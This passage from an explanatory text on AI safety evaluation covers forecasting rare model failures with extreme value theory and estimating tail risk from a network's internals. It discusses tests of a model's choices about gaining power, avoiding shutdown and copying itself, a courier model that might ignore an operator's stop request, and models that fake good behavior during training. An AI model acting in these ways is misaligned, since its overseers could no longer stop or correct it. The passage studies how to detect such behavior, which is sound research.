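A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but only for the kinds of conversation in the sample. If no operator ever asks the courier to stop, the probability that it would defy such a request could be anywhere from 0 to 1, even after a billion deliveries without a problem.

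### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Two queries that have produced no failures so far can have very different chances of producing one later. The rule of three ignores this difference, which Jones and colleagues use in their forecasts. They call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Repeated sampling can estimate it, but for some behaviors they calculate the probability of a specific response from the model's output probabilities.

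They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. The top 1 percent threshold indicates roughly what to expect from the riskiest of 100 queries, and the top 0.1 percent threshold does the same for 1,000. To extend this trend, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

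Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a failure with probability p = 0.0001, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
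| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have found nothing, but according to the forecast, a million queries would probably include some with a substantial risk.

Besides how risky the worst query will be, Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries exceed a chosen level of risk and the probability of at least one failure across all queries. That probability can be high even when every individual query looks safe.

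They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. Across all settings, their forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates would give developers false confidence. Their forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given risk were off by an average factor of about six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of thousands.

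The researchers also tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, using 100,000 different system prompts that assigned it jobs and personalities. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 for questions where no prompt in the initial sample had raised this probability above one half.

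This experiment combines staging with extrapolation. The researchers asked the model the shutdown question every time, then forecast how its answer would vary across system prompts. They didn't have to wait for a rare request, but a multiple-choice answer may differ from what the model would do with real tools.

Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change, for example because users adapt their requests to a model's weaknesses. Extrapolating from the highest scores misses a separate group of much riskier queries if none of them appeared in the sample.

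### Estimating risk from a network's internals

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to detect such a group without finding a single example of it. The aim is to calculate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

Suppose a model M receives an input x drawn from a distribution D, and a detector C outputs 1 if the model's action is catastrophic. If the probability of a catastrophic action is one in a trillion, even billions of samples will probably contain no failures. But researchers might still be able to work out from the network's structure what would have to happen inside it for a failure to occur.

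For example, suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a report is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. If the features tended to occur together, the true probability would be much higher, so the estimate depends on the assumption of independence.

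The proposal treats the model and the detector as one large network and works through it layer by layer.

1. Begin with a mathematical description of the distribution of inputs.
2. Approximate how the first layer transforms this distribution, for instance with a bell curve in many dimensions that has the right averages and correlations.
3. Repeat the approximation for each later layer.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

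A developer could then look for input distributions with a high estimated risk and train the model to lower it, instead of training only on individual failures. The method could also help expose a model that fakes good behavior in training. Such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested or had a real opportunity to cause harm. Even if those mistakes were too rare to appear in sampling, they could raise its estimated probability of catastrophe noticeably above that of a benign model.

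The approximations are least accurate for rare, high-stakes inputs, where accuracy matters most. Suppose an internal signal normally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a catastrophe occurs when it exceeds 5. The bell curve gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that one input in 10,000 is a stop request that sets the signal to 6. This barely changes the mean or standard deviation, so the estimate stays about the same, but the true probability is now at least 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times the estimate.

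The Alignment Research Center also considered describing each layer as a combination of independent features, which could represent the stop request separately. But such features are usually learned by optimizing a score for how accurately they describe typical behavior. A feature that matters only in a catastrophe adds almost nothing to that score, just as a rare state adds almost nothing to average reward. Finding a better score remained an open problem.

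The Alignment Research Center's experiments had not yet outperformed importance sampling, a standard technique that draws more samples from the inputs that seem most likely to cause a failure, then gives each a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. Later work has made progress mainly on narrower problems. Jones and colleagues describe research by Wu and Hilton (2024) that estimates how often a model would produce one particular token in response to artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues (2026) use staged sampling to estimate very low probabilities, but their method relies on the model's outputs, not its internals.

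Estimates based on a model's internals could in principle cover inputs that nobody has written down. But the input distribution must assign the rare situation some probability, and the detector must identify a bad response to it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector that catches most catastrophes without flagging useful behavior. In the courier example, the detector would have to classify driving past a shouting operator as a failure, even though the parcel arrives on time.
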